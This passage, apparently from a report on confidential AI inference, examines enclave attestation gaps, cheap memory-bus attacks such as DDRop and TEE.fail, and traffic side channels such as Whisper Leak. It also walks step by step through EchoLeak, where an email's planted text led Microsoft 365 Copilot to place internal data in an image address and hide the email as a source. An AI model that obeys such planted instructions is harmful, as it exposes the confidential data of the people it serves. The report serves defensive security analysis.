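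The automatic checks did no better. In May the registry listed 22 models from several services, and only one, from Venice, passed the registry's overall test. Some of the others failed because of routine problems, such as a server that didn't respond in time. The test covered the hardware's signatures, the measurement and the enclave's key, but not the key that encrypts the answer.

In its overall verdicts, the registry put Phala in the lowest category because of the remote logins, and NEAR AI one step higher because NEAR AI publishes every change to its configuration on a blockchain. The verdict on Phala looks right in hindsight. But publishing the changes doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw in the configuration.

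### Who checks an attestation

NEAR AI's better verdict assumed a strict client program that stores the expected measurements and, if they change, refuses to connect until somebody has reviewed the change. The program also checks that the model's name matches the one the user asked for. On May 5, it detected a service answering a request for DeepSeek with a Qwen model.

Most of Phala's users couldn't have done this in ordinary use because their requests came through OpenRouter, where their encrypted connections ended. OpenRouter could have checked Phala's enclaves for them, but they would then have had to trust OpenRouter, which could also read their prompts.

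Users who did connect directly had to choose their verification software carefully. According to the registry, Phala's verification program in May was reading signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without checking the signatures, so a forged statement would have passed as real. The registry's maintainers point out that their daily checks used the same program and had the same gap.

AI agents may be the least careful clients. The registry's maintainers examined the instructions Venice publishes for agents that use its service. The instructions misnamed the encryption protocol, linked to a page that didn't exist and left out all the standard checks. An agent that followed them would have trusted the first key it received. If the law firm's agent set up its own connection from such instructions, it would encrypt the contract without knowing who could decrypt it.

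### Could anyone trace the failures afterwards?

Defenders of enclaves can reply that the technology at least made these failures traceable. Miller explains that public logs keep the attestations and code changes, so people can later establish what ran on a given day. NEAR AI also stresses that its code and configurations remain public. The other providers in the Dragos study offered nothing comparable, and customers couldn't learn from OpenRouter which companies it had removed.

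The record supports this reply as far as causes are concerned.

| | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the problem | Dragos, an outsider | NEAR AI | KTibow, an outsider |
| What anyone could see beforehand | Developer systems with remote login | An administrative function without a password | A server that rewrites the answer key |
| What attestations can't establish | Which prompts the attacker copied | Which requests the intruder read | Whether anyone has ever replaced a key |

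Because NEAR AI's configuration was public, Miller could link to the lines where the password was missing and correct the company's account within weeks. Customers of a conventional provider would have had only the provider's account. Such public evidence also makes it harder for a company to deny a warning it ignored.

After a breach, however, the law firm urgently needs to know whether anyone read the contract, and it can't learn that from the attestations. They identify the approved software, and the thefts either left that software's measurement unchanged or happened outside the enclave. NEAR AI could say only that the intruder "could" have observed confidential requests. At Venice, an enclave would produce the same attestation whether or not somebody had swapped the key.

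Enclaves didn't help much with detection either. Phala's customers had a hardware-signed record of a badly configured system for months, but only stolen bait showed that somebody was exploiting a weakness. The bait worked equally well on providers without enclaves.

Moore therefore recommends that customers plant canaries in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a breach. Moore also recommends that they choose the underlying providers themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces. For the most sensitive work, a company can run a model on its own hardware. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. A canary protects passwords better than it protects the merger, because a thief has to try a password to profit from it, and that sets off the alarm. Someone who learns from a prompt that Northgate is buying Ellery can profit by buying Ellery's shares, which doesn't set off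 the alarm.

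## Attacks by someone who can touch the server: DDRop and its predecessors

The intruders at Phala and NEAR AI came in over the network. Someone who can open the server's case can instead attack the exposed wiring between the processor and the main memory modules, which carries everything the processor stores there. In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published an attack that uses this wiring. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and makes chosen writes disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, this was enough to read a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge an attestation.

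### Encryption without a check on age

A processor could detect old data by keeping a counter for each cache line, the 64-byte unit in which data moves to and from memory, and raising the counter with every write. A server with a terabyte of memory has about 16 billion cache lines, and an eight-byte counter for each would take up an eighth of the memory, far more than fits on the processor. The counters would have to sit in main memory, where an attacker could restore their old values too. The known solution is an *integrity tree*, in which further counters protect the first ones, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the chip. If each node covers eight below it, a terabyte needs about 12 levels. The chip can cache part of the tree, but many reads and writes would still need extra memory accesses.

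Intel's first SGX chips, made for personal computers, protected against old data. This protection, called *freshness*, is the assurance that a value is the last one written to its address. Server chips dropped it to cover more memory. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of one of the earlier attacks, reports an increase from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. That increase makes it practical to run a whole virtual machine with a large model's serving software in an enclave.

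The encryption also has a weakness. Intel's chips encrypt memory 16 bytes at a time and mix in the address, so the same value produces different ciphertext at different addresses (Intel, 2025). But at one address and under one key, the same value always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose the law firm's agent stores a setting at a fixed address in its enclave. The setting is ALLOW if the agent may contact outside tools and DENY if it may not.

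| Time | The agent writes | Ciphertext on the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | ALLOW | 7c… |
| 9:05 | DENY | e1… |
| 9:10 | ALLOW | 7c… |
| 9:15 | DENY | e1… |

Someone watching the wiring can't decrypt anything, but can see that the encrypted value at 9:10 is the same as at 9:00. If the agent contacts a tool shortly after both times, 7c… probably means ALLOW, and the watcher can read every later change. The merger contract is harder to read this way because its text has too many possible values to list and seldom repeats at the same address.

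An attacker who can also alter memory doesn't need to know what the ciphertext means. They can save 7c… at 9:10 and put it back after 9:15. The processor decrypts it correctly, and the agent keeps contacting tools even though its last instruction was DENY. Blocking the 9:15 write has the same effect, because 7c… stays in place.

A hypervisor can't do this with software alone. SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops it from swapping in old pages, and Intel's paper lists protection against replayed data for software attacks, but not for physical attacks in either of Intel's memory modes. These checks don't stop a device on the wiring, which acts after the processor has finished them.

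### The attacks of 2025

According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier research estimated that the equipment for tapping a server's memory cost around $170,000. Three attacks in 2025 each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, showed that a cheap device could change what the processor read by making two addresses lead to the same place in DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Intel encrypts all the SGX memory of one processor with a single key, so the researchers could copy a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave and have the processor decrypt it there. They also broke AMD's attestation. According to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025), they saved the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a malicious one was starting, so AMD's security processor attested the malicious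 machine as genuine.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that an attacker can extract the key that signs SGX attestations by observing memory traffic without altering it. The researchers did this by building a dictionary of ciphertexts, much like the table above. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the price of the second-hand equipment below $1,000.

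On October 22, 2025, Keysight wrote that neither earlier attack directly applied to DDR5 memory or Intel TDX. The WireTap group's next attack, TEE.fail, became public on October 28. It read traffic on the DDR5 memory bus and extracted an Intel key that underlies both SGX and TDX attestation. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, which means the machine had every available fix.

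TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 chips. These chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device attached to the memory wiring can still read the ciphertext. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's signing routine was designed not to leak information through its timing.

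### What DDRop added

A DDRop attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor and startup firmware, plus one brief visit to install the device. Everything after that happens in software. The parts cost $159 per device, not counting research and assembly. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 was bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which an operator might notice, but DDRop lets it run at full speed. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack in which a device on the wiring interferes with DDR5 memory instead of only monitoring it, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

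TDX's firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine may use. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped some of the firmware's updates to these tables, so that old contents they had chosen stayed in place. Their own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory.

In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, because they could only replace the victim's encrypted settings with data that decrypts to random bits. Afterwards they restored the original ciphertext. The victim kept running, and its attestation showed nothing unusual. If the victim were a model server, the copied memory could include the merger contract and probably the keys for the encrypted channel to the GPU.

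The researchers also forged a measurement by starting a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwriting its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. TDX then produced a validly signed report containing the false value. The law firm's client would find the expected measurement, a valid signature and its own random number in the report, and would send the contract to the attacker.

DDRop also works against Scalable SGX, the server version of SGX, and against AMD SEV-SNP, where a protected program can end up using stale data. The debug-mode and forgery results apply only to TDX.

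| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main results | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Plaintext from SGX; false SEV-SNP attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Key behind SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | Plaintext from TDX; false TDX attestation; stale data on SGX and SEV-SNP | $159 |

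### What a stolen attestation key can do

An attacker who copies an enclave's memory gets the data that one machine held at that moment, but an attacker who steals an attestation key can set up a fake enclave on any computer, without further access to the server the key came from.

A thief with the key can forge the report that the law firm's client checks, including an approved measurement and the firm's random number. The thief can also insert a hash of their own connection key, which defeats the link between attestation and connection that stopped the relay attack in the Stanford protocol. A public log of releases like WhatsApp's doesn't help, because the thief can claim a measurement that is already in the log.

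An attacker who can forge the processor's report can also mislead the client about the GPU. NVIDIA's signature shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The client trusts that this GPU is doing the client's work only because the processor's report identifies the software that passed on the GPU's evidence. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own. Omega includes a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, but this wouldn't prevent the attack, since anyone who can sign the processor's report can put any hash in it.

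Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, the software that Phala's and NEAR AI's services run on. They ran a chat interface for a language model without an enclave, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. A customer would have had no technical way to tell that the enclave was missing.

Leaking the memory of a single enclave can do comparable damage if it holds a key that many machines share. Secret, a blockchain network for confidential programs, gave the same master key to the enclave on every validating machine. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking one machine's enclave, without forging any attestation. A key broker that runs in an enclave and holds the keys to a whole firm's documents would be a similar target.

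An attacker can use a stolen key on other machines, but DDRop's false report comes from the machine with the device in it, so the attacker has to keep using that machine.

### Is the cloud host part of the threat?

AMD and Intel both place physical attacks outside their *threat model*, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD said it plans no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that makes memory addresses overlap. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, because it had described these limits in 2021. Intel kept that position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025).

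De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. This kind of attack can't have been a surprise, since Intel had listed physical replay as unprotected in its own paper ten months earlier.

The manufacturers' technical documents do disclose the limit, but customers buy enclaves to avoid trusting the host, which has physical access to the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the technology appeals because it separates whoever runs the chip, whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. That separation fails if whoever runs the chip can attack it with $159 of parts. Intel's public language also suggests broader protection than the technical documents do. Valamehr (2026), in the Intel article *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, says TDX aims to protect workloads even against "malicious insiders".

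Valamehr may have meant administrators who work only through software. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say that technicians and contractors with access to server racks could install their device. They also mention people who tamper with servers during delivery and authorities with the legal power to demand access. An enclave on today's servers still makes spying much harder for most of a host's staff, but it can't protect the merger contract from a host that is willing to send someone to the rack to read it.

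What the companies treat as in scope also seems to depend on what they can repair. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, yet AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. Memory encryption, however, is built into the processor's circuits, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change it.

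### Stronger checks on memory

TDX has an optional *cryptographic integrity* mode, which stores a check code of 28 or 29 bits with each cache line. The code replaces some error-correction data, so it uses no extra memory bandwidth but leaves the server less able to correct memory faults. Because the code depends on the virtual machine's key, this mode stops a DDRop attacker from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine. The attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, because its data is under their own key.

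The code doesn't ensure freshness either. It depends on the ciphertext, the address and the key, but not on when the processor wrote the line, so an old line with its old code still passes the check.

Software can make eavesdropping harder by adding new random data to a sensitive value at every write, so that the ciphertext changes each time. Intel suggests this method, which requires additional storage. It would hide the repetition in the ALLOW and DENY example, but an attacker could still put back the old ciphertext, which includes the old random data.

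A complete repair needs new hardware. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes encrypting the check codes as they cross the wiring, using counters that the processor and the memory module advance together. An old code would not match the current count, and a dropped write should make the two counts differ. This avoids the large integrity tree but requires extra circuits in some of the memory chips, so both memory makers and processor makers would have to adopt it, and it would not protect servers already in use.

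### Revoking stolen keys

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company restores trust after a flaw. Intel adds updated components to the trusted computing base, and customers can then use attestation to check that a machine has them. This works when an update removes the flaw, but after TEE.fail there was no such update to require, and the compromised machine already had the best status Intel gives.

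Intel could still revoke the certificate of a machine whose key had been stolen, but someone would first have to discover the theft. A listening device changes nothing that attestation measures, and a careful thief could use the key against only a few chosen customers to avoid notice. Revoking the certificates of every vulnerable processor would stop the thief but also shut down most of the confidential computing that customers now use.

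### Evidence of where the machine is

The remaining option is to check who has custody of the server. Ordinary attestation identifies software and hardware but not their location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the diverted connections described in the section on the Stanford protocol to the same omission, and lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products.

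Intel says a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. A customer could then accept only processors on a cloud company's list. A key stolen from a processor not on the list would fail this check even though its signature is valid. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are building such checks. These projects needed them most because many let any computer with a valid attestation join from anywhere.

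*TEE Anchor* calls proof of which organization manages a server an indirect but effective defense until the hardware improves. The proof is effective against outsiders, but whether it protects against the host depends on which organization it identifies. For instance, WhatsApp's log of chip certificates is meant to show that the machines belong to Meta, the same company Private Processing is supposed to keep out. Proof that Meta has custody would exclude a thief's computer, but not a Meta technician with a device like DDRop.

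*Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, and suggests large cloud providers, whose data centers are tightly guarded and often at undisclosed addresses. The law firm could do this by choosing a model service that runs in another company's cloud and accepting only that company's processors. The model provider would then have no physical access to the server, and an attacker would have to get past the cloud company's guards. The firm would still have to trust the cloud company not to attack its own machines, and to resist or at least disclose a government's demand to do so.

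## What encrypted traffic reveals by its size and timing: Whisper Leak

Someone on the network between the law firm and the model can't access the server or decrypt anything, but they can see the size and timing of each encrypted message. These reveal a good deal because of how language models deliver their answers.

A model generates one token at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group as soon as it is ready. Each piece usually travels in its own TLS record, the unit in which TLS encrypts data. Encryption hides the text but reveals its length, because the record is longer than the text by a constant amount.

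### From tokens to record sizes

Suppose the lawyer asks whether the exclusivity clause conflicts with Ellery's earlier agreement, and the model answers "Yes, the clause conflicts." In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's chat site wraps each token in 102 bytes of fixed data. With that overhead, the eavesdropper would see the sizes in the last column.

| Token | Characters, including the space before it | Record size in bytes |
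|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 105 |
| , | 1 | 103 |
| the | 4 | 106 |
| clause | 7 | 109 |
| conflicts | 10 | 112 |
| . | 1 | 103 |

Subtracting 102 from each size gives the token lengths. If the answer had begun with "No", the first record would have been 104 bytes, so an eavesdropper who knew the question could tell the answer from a one-byte difference. An eavesdropper who didn't know the question would find this harder, because many sentences have tokens of these lengths.

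In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to find the most likely sentences for a given sequence of token lengths. Their attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to every streamed token. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes the 2024 attack as a forerunner of the one it presents.

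Putting several tokens in one record hides their individual lengths, but not always their number. DeepSeek's API grouped tokens this way but repeated about 264 bytes of overhead for each one. An 804-byte record therefore had to contain three tokens totaling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12).

The number of tokens in a group can reveal information about the text. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them at once. The guesses are right more often in predictable text, so predictable passages arrive in bigger groups. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how a network observer can use these groups to recognize private queries, and Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked real services in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell ten legal topics apart using only the number of tokens per group. They were right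 54 to 65% of the time on systems that produce several tokens per step, but no better than chance on GPT-4o.

### One topic among 10,000 conversations

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, wanted to know whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one chosen topic. They didn't try to reconstruct the text. The eavesdropper only listens, and might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

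McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted responses and used them to train three kinds of classifier, one based on decision trees, one on a recurrent neural network, and one on a small language model that processed the sizes and times as if they were words. They held back a fifth of the phrasings for testing.

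Whisper Leak scores its classifiers by a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found), where 100% means perfect separation. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 models. The paper's text reports scores above 98% for all 17, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or more. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral's large model, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone reached 64%.

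A real eavesdropper would be looking for something rare, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They calculated that on 17 models, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on a small test. The published figures imply that it contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among them would correspond to about 4.3 in 10,000, while a classifier with 20% recall finds on average 0.2 targets in the same traffic. Precision would then be

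0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%

So "100% precision" means that the classifier made no mistakes in about 2,300 tries, and a single mistake would have greatly changed the result. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the result conservatively. They also point out that the attack improved with more training data, and that an eavesdropper could become more certain by watching one person over several conversations.

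McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined to act or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random-length text to each piece of a streamed response, as Cloudflare does. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think the remaining leak probably poses no practical risk with current techniques.

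That may be true of the providers' own services, but many people use models through another company's program. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full defenses in only one, the big companies' own chat sites. In the others, a company's server may receive padded or grouped tokens from the model provider, unpack them and stream them to the user one by one. On one such GPT-based chat program, the researchers identified the correct legal topic out of ten 89% of the time, with topics as narrow as the type of contract clause. They also used language models to reconstruct whole conversations by drafting text that fit the observed traffic, and recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. The attacker must be able to use the same program beforehand to collect examples, which any of the law firm's staff could do.

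### The rhythm of an agent's work

An agent gives the eavesdropper a longer series of upload sizes to study, because after every tool call its client sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. If the law firm's first upload is 200 kilobytes and the next is 208, the deal register returned roughly 8 kilobytes of records. An increase of only a few hundred bytes would suggest that the register had no records on the target. The eavesdropper would also see the register's network address, unless the traffic went through a relay or gateway.

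*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such patterns reveal. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, coding and clinical reasoning. An observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, but not the addresses or the agents' messages to each other.

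| What the observer could use | Accuracy in naming the task (chance: 10%) |
|---|---|
| Sizes and timing | 85 to 86% |
| Timing and order only, with sizes removed | 54 to 59% |
| One agent's traffic | 66.5 to 78% |
| Training examples from teams organized differently | 52% |

The second row matters most for defenders because it means that making every packet the same size wouldn't hide the task. However, the observer's job was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, so the traffic never crossed the internet, and the observer knew the ten possible tasks in advance. Learning that a law firm's agent is analyzing a contract would also tell an observer little they couldn't already guess. Identifying which deal the contract belongs to would be harder and more valuable, and that remains untested.

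Other studies looked at different parts of an agent's traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) covers the connection between a user and an agent, where the sequence of tool use produces recognizable bursts and pauses. Its method, AgentPrint, identified which agent a person was using with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.866. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) covers the messages that agents send each other. It reports that an observer who had seen only the first 40% of the messages could name the type of task 67% of the time, against 11% by chance. The observer could therefore act before the agents finished.

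### When the host watches the memory

The host of an enclave can also see all the network traffic and observe how the enclave uses memory. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TDXRay* that most deployments of confidential VMs exclude leaks of this kind from their threat model. Their attack requires control of the hypervisor but no device on the memory wiring.

Hornetz and colleagues carried out the attack on tokenization that WhatsApp's auditors had only suspected was possible, using a real Intel TDX machine. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block a page of an enclave's memory, a function meant for moving virtual machines between servers. When the enclave next tries to access that page, the processor pauses the enclave and tells the hypervisor which page it was. By also timing its own accesses to the same memory, the hypervisor can narrow the location of the enclave's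 access to 64 bytes.

The attacker sends the model service prompts that each repeat a single token and records which memory pages the service touches. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the resulting map stays valid until the serving program restarts. When a customer's prompt arrives, the attacker records the sequence of lookups, translates it back into pieces of text, and has another language model clean up the text. Of 500 one-sentence questions, the attack recovered 287 perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. From longer prompts containing invented personal profiles, it extracted complete credit card details 79% of the time with Llama 3.2 and 94% with Gemma 3. The test program ran entirely on the CPU, but Hornetz and colleagues argue that using a GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, since tokenization normally happens before data reaches the GPU.

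Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, also attacked a language model in a TDX enclave. They exploited PowerInfer, a serving program that skips the parts of the model a given token doesn't activate, so the pages of weights it reads depend on the text. The researchers monitored just 100 of the model's neurons and tried the most likely next words in their own copy of the model until one produced a matching pattern. The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original where 1 is a perfect match, and the monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%. The attack requires a copy of the base model's weights, and they showed it only for a model running on the main processor.

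Many models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) concludes that these selections reveal almost as much as the text itself, but does not explain how an attacker would observe them. *MoEcho* (2025) describes a way to do this on ordinary processors. The attacker pushes all the experts out of memory, waits for the model to produce a token, and then uses timing to tell which experts have been loaded again.

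The observer can also be another customer. Services often keep the key-value cache of earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same words, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. A rival who suspected the merger could send "Northgate will acquire" followed by one company name after another, and a noticeably fast response would suggest that someone else had already sent those words. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three attacks that rebuilt other users' prompts through shared caches with a 100% success rate. An enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker only sends ordinary requests. The proposed fix adds a secret tied to each user when the server looks up a cache entry, so one customer's guesses never match another's entries.

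| What leaks | Who can observe it | Shown on a real confidential platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookups during tokenization | Host | Yes, Intel TDX |
| Weights that the model skips | Host | Yes, Intel TDX without a GPU |
| Choice of experts | Another program on the machine | No |
| Hits in a cache shared between users | Another customer | No |
| Group sizes in speculative decoding | Network | No, ordinary services |
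| Movement of memory pages between processor and GPU | Another customer of the same GPU | No |

The last row refers to *PAGE404* (2026), in which one user of a partitioned NVIDIA GH200 estimated how many tokens a neighbor's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) extends cache attacks to the outputs of models running on a user's own computer. A "no" in the table means only that nobody has shown the attack there. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation as an open problem for confidential agents.

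Intel and AMD leave the fix to others. Intel's notice about the attack, *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the enclave can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's own *TDXRay* says that SEV-SNP is not meant to stop any of the techniques.

Such software now exists for tokenization. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token tables in a secretly shuffled order and adds dummy reads, so the host sees only accesses to random places. The tables need frequent reshuffling, which is slow, but their contents never change, so OTRO can read from one shuffled copy while it reshuffles others. It also prepares the next part of a long prompt while the GPU works on the previous part. At realistic prompt lengths on a TDX machine with an H100, the first token arrived as quickly as without protection for three of the four models tested. A standard method made users wait 3.1 times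 as long on average. The host can still see the prompt's length.

### What padding costs

The obvious remedy on the network is to make every record the same size. Without padding, a 500-token answer takes about 53 kilobytes, assuming 4.5 characters per token, which is about the average that McDonald and Bar Or use, and DeepSeek's overhead of 102 bytes per token.

| Sending method | Calculation | Total |
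|---|---|---|
| One token per record, unpadded | 500 × 106.5 bytes | 53 kilobytes |
| One token per record, padded to 128 bytes | 500 × 128 bytes | 64 kilobytes |
| One token per record, padded to 1,400 bytes, nearly a full network packet | 500 × 1,400 bytes | 700 kilobytes |
| Five tokens per record, padded to 256 bytes | 100 × 256 bytes | 26 kilobytes |

Padding to 128 bytes adds only 20% to the traffic and hides the length of any token up to 26 characters. Grouping five tokens before padding halves the traffic if the server adds its overhead once per group. But at 50 tokens per second, the first token of each group waits 80 milliseconds for the other four. With either method, an observer can still count the records and infer the length of the answer.

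McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, but these defenses worked unusually badly on that model. The other entries in this table follow from how each method works.

| Defense | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Small | None | Timing and number of records; the score fell from 97.5 to 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | None, often a saving | A fraction of a second | Total size of each group; the score fell from 98.2 to 94.8% |
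| Fake records at random times | Two to three times the traffic | None | Patterns beneath the noise; the score fell from 98.1 to 93.3% |
| Random delay | None | As long as the delays | All sizes, and timing when averaged over many conversations |
| Equal records at a constant rate | Continuous traffic, even when idle | Depends on the rate | That a connection exists and how long it stays open |

Grouping worked much better on most other models. Constant-rate sending protects best, but one rate has to suit very different messages. A 256-byte record every tenth of a second would carry a chat answer comfortably and use about 220 megabytes a day, but uploading a 200-kilobyte contract at that rate would take 78 seconds. At a megabyte per second, the upload would take a fifth of a second, but the connection would use 86 gigabytes a day. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*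 (2026) argues that any compromise with lower overhead must leak something if different messages leave distinguishable patterns and the observer records sizes and times. The leak could still be too small to use.

Agents have an advantage here because nobody reads a tool call while the model is writing it, and the client can't act on it until it is complete. The service could send each call as a single padded message with almost no added delay. An observer could still see the pauses between calls, and also the growing uploads unless the client padded them.

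An enclave does not hide the size or timing of traffic by itself. The serving software inside determines how much to send and when, while the host carries the packets and controls when the enclave runs. The software has to add padding inside the enclave, because the host would otherwise see the true sizes. Any gateway that decrypts the traffic has to pad it again before forwarding it. Attestation can at least show the law firm that it is connected to a reviewed version of the software that pads answers.

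## When the agent itself sends the data out: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can access. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called this EchoLeak, and it is a *zero-click* attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The vulnerability is listed in the public catalog as CVE-2025-32711. The outsider needed no access to a server, memory module or network cable, because Copilot itself sent the data.

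### One email in, internal data out

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means that before answering a question, it searches the employee's data for relevant text and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how an outsider's email could enter the prompt this way and how internal data could then leave. None of Microsoft's safeguards along this path stopped the attack.

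| Movement of data | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives in the employee's mailbox | Spam and malware filters | The email contained only ordinary text |
| The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search adds the email to the prompt | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The text read like a business request to a person |
| The model copies sensitive details from the prompt into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
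| The employee's program loads an image from that address | A rule that allows images only from approved domains | The address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service, which was on the approved list |
| The Teams service fetches the outsider's page, and the request carries the details | None | The service fetched outside addresses for anyone who asked |

The planted text changed only what the model wrote. The rest of the attack used ordinary features of web software. Many programs load images automatically, and the rule about approved domains applied only to the server that received the first request, not to where that server would send the data next. The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. The email also told the model not to mention the email as a source.

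Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Aim Labs calls this a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but the correct term is confidentiality, because the attack copied data without altering it. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring company, lists a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity on its page *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

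*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

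Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, whereas Reddy and Gujral describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", the combination in one system of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The law firm's agent needs all three to do its job, because it reads the secret contract, reads documents that outsiders wrote and sends queries to the deal register.

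Later attacks fit Willison's view. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported another way to get data out of Copilot, which required one click. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more that required no clicks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. A sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic did not. Microsoft fixed all three routes between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

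The team behind ReLeak, which had also found EchoLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. That seems fair for Copilot. Microsoft had repaired each route that researchers reported, but an unread email could still make the assistant look for another.

### The same attack on attested enclaves

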